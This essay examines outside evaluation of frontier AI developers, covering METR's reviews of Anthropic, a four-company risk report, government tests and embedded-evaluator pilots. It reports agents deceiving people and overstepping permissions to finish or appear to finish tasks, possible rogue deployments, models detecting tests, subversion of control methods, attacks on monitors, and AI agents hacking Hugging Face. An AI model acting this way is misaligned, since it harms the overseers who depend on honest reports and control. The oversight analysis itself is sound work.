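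In one of its private answers, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. The disclosure slightly reduced METR's worry about that ability, but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised its report in early March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR then published reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original. This is good practice, because readers who saw only a review of the revised report would not know how much Anthropic had needed to correct.

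METR was most critical in May 2026, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

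The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule a danger threshold in or out, and it labelled the table containing the key question as covering abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

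METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic had considered only full automation. It argued that AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, and that this might be just as dangerous.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. METR expected Anthropic to make small corrections, fixing its count of the survey answers and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements.

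Anthropic could have vetoed this review but allowed it to be published without redactions, which is fairly good evidence that the company tolerates public criticism of its reasoning. However, METR found no critical issue in any of its three reviews, so nobody has yet seen what happens when the reviewer rejects the developer's conclusion.

Timing is a further weakness. In both 2026 reviews, METR relied partly on the model's record in public use for reassurance. That evidence doesn't exist before a release, when a review could do the most good. A review also took four to ten weeks from the first shared document to publication, which is a long time for a company in a hurry to launch.

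### Four companies at once

Each of these reviews started from Anthropic's own argument. In February 2026, METR began a pilot that instead examined the AI agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In May it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers February 16 to March 16. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the companies, says the report is over 300 pages long.

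METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is a much more promising way to catch misaligned models than assessing one model when it goes on sale, by which time staff may already be using it.

All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. Some of this overlapped with the 2025 checklist. For example, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

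METR combined these answers with its own testing on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also studied incidents that companies had reported to it privately and drew on the work of a METR researcher who had spent three weeks inside Anthropic.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. As a courtesy, it sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

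The main question was whether agents could start what METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

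The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

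None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. This was an advance on a review METR had published less than two weeks earlier, which Anthropic could have vetoed. The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without notice. A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its information.

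METR acknowledged making concessions to keep the companies on board. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR needs the companies to cooperate next time, which could explain this caution. Fees can't explain it, because METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it does use a lot of free model access. A reader commenting on METR's summary thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

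METR stands by its conclusions, and there is little reason to doubt them as a judgement about the four companies as a group. METR deliberately avoided comparing the companies, so readers will learn little about which is the most careless.

### What governments tested

UK AISI kept testing individual models. Its publications include alignment tests of three Claude models in November 2025, one of them a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, and a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

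AISI's best-known test of the period was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The institute had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 when the institute tested it a month later.

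The simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI did not set out to judge Anthropic either. An auditor would also have needed to check whether the company's safeguards matched the danger and whether it had followed its own policy in deciding who could use the model.

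The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. It can also run tests in classified settings, which a private auditor would struggle to match because some of the most relevant knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks is secret.

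But government testers choose which of their results the public sees. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The evaluations NIST names in its list of the centre's work since mid-2025 all focus on Chinese models. The centre also acts as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government and tracks how American AI compares with foreign competitors. Companies don't pay for its conclusions, but it is not a neutral party when it compares American models with Chinese ones.

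Assessors could test most Chinese models without an agreement, because the developers publish the weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights at its release. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused to develop working exploits when the request did not sound malicious. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyberattacks or safeguards.

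The centre also tested a developer's claim directly. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran tests it had committed to in advance, including some that DeepSeek could not have seen, and put the gap at about eight months. This was a form of verification that didn't depend on DeepSeek's cooperation, but it covered only capability and cost. Published weights don't show how a company trains its staff, handles incidents or decides that a model is ready.

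Moonshot's Kimi K3 was harder to examine because the way Moonshot was hosting it let UK AISI and CAISI run only some of their cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

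### Coverage by developer

METR also ran some narrower tests. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and measured the capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (METR, 2025), which CAISI also tested. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table lists the main published assessments to August 2026. "None listed" means METR, UK AISI and CAISI list no published assessment devoted to that developer, though another assessor may have published one.

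| Developer | Assessor and date | Scope | Access | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, October 2025 | Company's argument about sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, one interview | Company checked for confidential information |
| Anthropic | METR, March 2026 | Company's argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Company could redact or veto |
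| Anthropic | METR, May 2026 | Company's argument about automated research | Internal review, survey questions, monitoring results | Company could redact or veto |
| Anthropic | UK AISI, November 2025 to May 2026 | Alignment and hacking ability of several models | Some models before release | Institute published results |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR, May 2026 | Risk from agents used inside the companies | Best internal models, raw chain of thought, non-public information | Companies could redact or leave silently, but not veto |
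| OpenAI | METR, November 2025 and June 2026 | Capabilities of two models | Models before release | METR published results |
| OpenAI | UK AISI, spring 2026 | Hacking ability of GPT-5.5 | Model access | Institute published results |
| Microsoft | None listed | Testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, May 2026 | – | – |
| xAI | None listed | Testing agreement with CAISI, May 2026 | – | – |
| Amazon | None listed | Partner in a METR pilot | – | – |
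| DeepSeek | CAISI, May 2026 | Capability and cost of V4 Pro | Public weights | No company approval needed |
| Moonshot | CAISI, November 2025; UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking; hacking ability of Kimi K3 | Public weights for K2; hosted model for K3 | Institutes published results |
| Z.ai | CAISI, July 2026 | Capability, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2 | Public weights | No company approval needed |
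| Alibaba | None listed | – | – | – |

Of these eleven developers, four let an outsider use non-public information to assess risks inside the company and publish a conclusion. None had done so by the summer of 2025. Meta is the most surprising of the four, since Brundage and colleagues had described its use of outside testers as inconsistent only months earlier. Three Chinese companies had their models tested from the outside, in each case after release. The other four have no listed assessment, although three of them had agreed to some kind of testing or pilot.

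The assessment of all four companies had happened once, and only Anthropic had anything like a regular schedule of outside reviews. METR published three reviews of Anthropic's reports in just over six months, then reviewed parts of the company's August 2026 report that October and November. Even so, each review required a separate decision. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review but had not used it by the time Anthropic published the August report.

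All the deeper assessments involved companies that had agreed to them, so the results may not hold for other companies. METR's conclusion that rogue deployments would have been small and fragile applies to four companies that were confident enough in their practices, or concerned enough about their reputation, to let METR examine them. Agents at xAI or Alibaba might have been less capable, and so less dangerous, or the companies might have been monitoring them less closely.

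METR also names Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the Frontier Risk Report. Amazon may have taken part in a separate project, joined for a later round, or used the right to leave silently. The pilot's terms prevent outsiders from knowing which.

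## Do the embedded evaluators of late 2026 amount to auditors?

METR mostly examined Anthropic from outside the company until the summer of 2026, and by that year Anthropic could veto its reviews. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff a workspace in its offices and dropped the veto. A month later OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company, on narrower terms.

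METR's work at Anthropic met the definition of an audit at least once that autumn. The projects at OpenAI were only starting in late November, and they range from a check of four stated claims to something close to contract research.

### The September pledges

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack shook the field and that worries about catastrophic risk reached a wide public. METR did a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on September 30. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a wave of incidents, after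 which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down AI development, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies.

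The essay proposed verifying that a company keeps its own commitments, which is effectively a compliance audit. It also proposed other work, which makes up most of what evaluators have agreed to do since then.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on September 12. Altman too promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could keep its word by letting a research group run a few tests, without ever undergoing an audit. Anthropic's summary also mentions no minimum level of access and no right to publish. Still, a signed accord is firmer than what the UK government got in 2023, when nobody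 could later produce a written commitment.

OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger promise.

Amodei had addressed the proposal to every frontier company, but there is much less evidence of action by the other large American developers. Google and Meta shared their best internal models with METR for its risk report in early 2026, and that remains their best-documented step. In METR's list of its work from September to early November, every assessment of a named company concerns Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to testing by CAISI, but such testing doesn't place an outsider inside the company.

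### Why test before a model is finished?

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that is about to go on sale. At the end of September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

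Apollo gives three general reasons. A misaligned model may do its worst damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by starting a rogue deployment or poisoning its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models can often detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is less reassuring.

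Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing still seems right, because a test at the end of development can't prevent something that happened earlier. METR had argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release.

But this doesn't mean evaluators need to work like employees. A company worried about early versions could send them out for testing, as it does with finished ones. The argument about procedures is a better justification for embedding. An outsider can read a company's monitoring policy, but probably has to look at the records and talk to the people involved to find out whether staff follow it.

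Tests of finished models remain useful because the finished model is the one customers get. METR published a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same month that Anthropic promised to embed evaluators.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR staff got company equipment and a workspace. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This is more specific than "employee-like" access, since a company's accountants and researchers see very different things.

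Anthropic can no longer block METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). It can still require redactions, which it described as narrow.

Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It would therefore let evaluators see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Its conditions are that evaluators have expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it. Critics doubt that METR is independent enough or has enough staff for the task.

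The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic, with less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's attack. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access.

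Five days after the announcement, METR published another review still under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing and asked only for small changes to wording and method.

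### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its pilot on November 16, with Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, METR, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. OpenAI gives them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each project needs. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

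Apollo's project looks the most like an audit on paper. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. OpenAI has put forward four claims for them to check:

- Training did not reward subversion.
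- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned its way towards it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

An outsider could test any of these claims, unlike most of what companies publish about safety. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour its monitors have flagged. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess.

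Its rules on conversations with staff are tighter. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

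Transluce has the shortest project and the most detailed published terms. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what they will see: a handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases (its written arguments that a model is safe enough). At least one of the models is available only inside OpenAI.

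But Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models, which is a serious gap because a company's riskiest model may be an internal one. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions. Brundage and colleagues accept redactions only if a company's board sees the full report, a condition this arrangement appears to satisfy.

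Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers computing costs, approves each team member, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

METR has agreed to one main project at OpenAI and preliminarily agreed to a second. In the main project, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample the model at different stages of training. The second project would test OpenAI's monitors. It would follow a three-week exercise, published in October, in which an employee from METR and another from Redwood Research attacked the company's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

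Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation and may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't a check on OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
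|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
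| Other limits on publishing | – | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best evidence of what deep access can achieve. The speed-up matters because a company whose models help build their successors could develop new models faster than outsiders can assess them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold.

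METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up was below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was true but incomplete, and only someone who had seen the private report could have shown how close the estimate was to two.

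METR had access from August 12 to October 29, so most of this work came before the announcement of the six embedded staff. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. One of the most useful facts was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, because METR could then place models that never went on sale on the same timeline as those that did.

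METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models, so it took the benchmark scores largely on trust. An AAL-2 auditor would have rerun some of the tests.

The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions of the calculation fitted the data about equally well.

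The newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. But Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR also looked into the cause of the speed-up and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR thought AI caused roughly 80 percent of the increase, though this estimate was subjective and very uncertain. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

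In informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates very little weight. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

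#### The redactions

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could, however, freely share its broadest conclusions about risk.

METR gave readers several ways to judge how much Anthropic's redactions mattered. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it described other gaps where they occurred in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. METR quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers",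 but did not endorse it. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he conceded that removing so much material would make the study harder for outsiders to verify, but defended the cuts, saying the material had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

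That reason has some merit. If the speed of AI research is itself the danger, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the danger. But the same reason would justify withholding nearly everything an outsider might want to know about automated research, and Anthropic also profits from keeping its methods secret. Outsiders can't tell which redactions Anthropic made for safety and which it made for commercial reasons.

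These redactions don't look narrow, either. METR says Anthropic could remove any non-public information. This may not be a fair test of the new terms, since METR's access began two months before the October announcement. It does show that an evaluator with a stronger right to publish can end up publishing less. In October Anthropic held a veto over a review based on a single document and cut nothing. But in November it redacted most of METR's best evidence, presumably because METR had seen much more information that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

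#### The companion review

On the same day METR published a shorter document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which comes closer to an audit. The study of acceleration estimated a quantity, and nobody had said in advance what estimate would count as a failure. In the review, METR checked Anthropic's written claims using the private report and other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

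METR had a claim to test, a threshold to test it against and confidential evidence, and it published a conclusion that was partly unwelcome. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It is unclear whether METR's review prompted the announcement.

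METR had still not rejected a company's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. The new right to publish has yet to face that test.

Cotra has a more basic worry, that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" such claims. Companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could show to be true or false. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a capable model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned in training how to pass such tests.

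This argument is persuasive on the largest question, whether a model is safe, but less so on smaller ones. An outsider doesn't need a mature science of misalignment to find out whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal use, or whether a published figure matches the private one. METR's correction of "less than two" was this kind of finding. But Cotra also argues that the field can't develop standards from opaque judgements, and six weeks later METR had to publish a judgement whose best evidence nobody outside could see.

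### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics of OpenAI's pilot mostly compare it with what Altman pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx said such conversations matter because staff "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what employees tell one another.

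Mowshowitz takes a more mixed view. He thinks that OpenAI voluntarily chose good partners for valuable investigations, but that the pilot plainly doesn't meet Altman's commitment and looks like a retreat from it. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step toward something better. His post also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can get official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

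The critics are right on the narrow question of the promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic gave METR more access a month earlier, when standards were also lacking. A partial standard also exists in AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and Transluce will use it to report its working conditions.

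But narrow access can still be deep. METR will be able to sample OpenAI's largest training run at different stages, while it never used the unreleased models in its November study of Anthropic. A few weeks with a model may teach an evaluator more about how it behaves than months of reading Slack. Slack and unplanned conversations are probably better for learning how a company behaves, which is more of an auditor's job.

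Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment that has broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. Their follow-through will be a good test of whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a start.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The restrictions on talking to staff drew more attention because OpenAI had announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

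The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator could still pass on something that company policy protects, and a company could enforce such a policy more strictly against people who embarrass it. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell what happened.

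Whoever was right, an OpenAI employee had reason after October to wonder whether a frank conversation with METR could end their career. This affects audits because an evaluator needs employees to volunteer things the company didn't think to mention or would prefer not to. The approved list in Apollo's terms might help, since the people on it know they have permission to talk. It doesn't help an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something wrong, and that may be the person an auditor most needs to hear from.

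### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's essay cited a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the idea in October when it compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. The comparison is fair as a description of their daily work, since both groups are outsiders who work on site, see confidential records and learn how the organization really runs.

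The law makes the two jobs very different. US bank examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. The bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

METR and the assessors at OpenAI have none of these powers. Anthropic could decline METR's requests during the November study, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access and which Transluce staff may come in. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and even writes that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges is right about authority, but the suspicion, written in mid-September, seems too strong now that METR has shown publicly that Anthropic's wording about its own speed was less informative than it could have been.

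Evaluators do have one freedom that bank examiners lack, which is to publish their findings. Examiners' reports are confidential, and a bank that gets a bad one isn't allowed to show it to its customers. Examiners can be effective despite this secrecy because their agency can act on what they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it can tell the public, and a redaction weakens it more than it would weaken an examiner.

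## Are there enough competent and independent auditors?

METR had about 35 employees in August 2026. By mid-October, six of its staff were working from Anthropic's offices, and in November it agreed to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. Placing six people at each of eleven leading developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba, would take 66 people, almost twice METR's August headcount.

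### The supply of people

Few other organisations have much experience of this work. Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are only starting to work inside OpenAI, SecureBio evaluates Anthropic, and the British and American government institutes mostly test models. Deep assessments also take a lot of labour. Apollo's six staff will spend four months on four claims at one company, a total of two years of one person's time.

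Money is a smaller obstacle. An AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, so auditing all eleven developers once a year would cost $3.3 million to $6.6 million. METR told donors in November 2025 that each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million the following year. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, would like a team many times larger and can raise the money for it, but can't find enough qualified people. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year at the time.

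Developers also release models quickly. Anthropic alone announced or released at least four major models between November 2025 and September 2026. METR took four to ten weeks to review a single risk report, so one small team could just about keep up with Anthropic, but not with several such companies at once.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues for much bigger audit teams. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Probably no existing evaluator could meet this standard for a whole frontier developer. It seems too strict for an audit of a few specific claims, but a team without a biologist can't judge a claim about biological weapons.

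Large professional firms could add staff faster than non-profits can. Accenture is already evaluating Anthropic. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI complains that many evaluations measure only performance and miss, for example, how often a model writes insecure code. Accountants are also interested. In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), the head of the accountancy body ACCA calls for assessments that go beyond checklists and are led by people with the right skills and ethics.

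These firms are probably best suited to compliance audits, where much of the work is checking approval logs and interviewing staff. It is much less clear whether they could detect that a model was hiding an ability. Many also sell consulting, and a firm that earns money helping clients adopt a developer's models has a reason not to embarrass that developer.

An auditor that holds a developer's secrets must also protect them. METR, a non-profit of 35 people with access to several frontier developers, is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody got any sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased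 its spending on security.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and ran into a problem that hiring more people would not have solved. METR had fairly good access. OpenAI provided the final version of the model through its API, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also sent a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to key parts of the questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

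METR usually measures a model by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks rated by how long a skilled person would need, then fits a curve to the results. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

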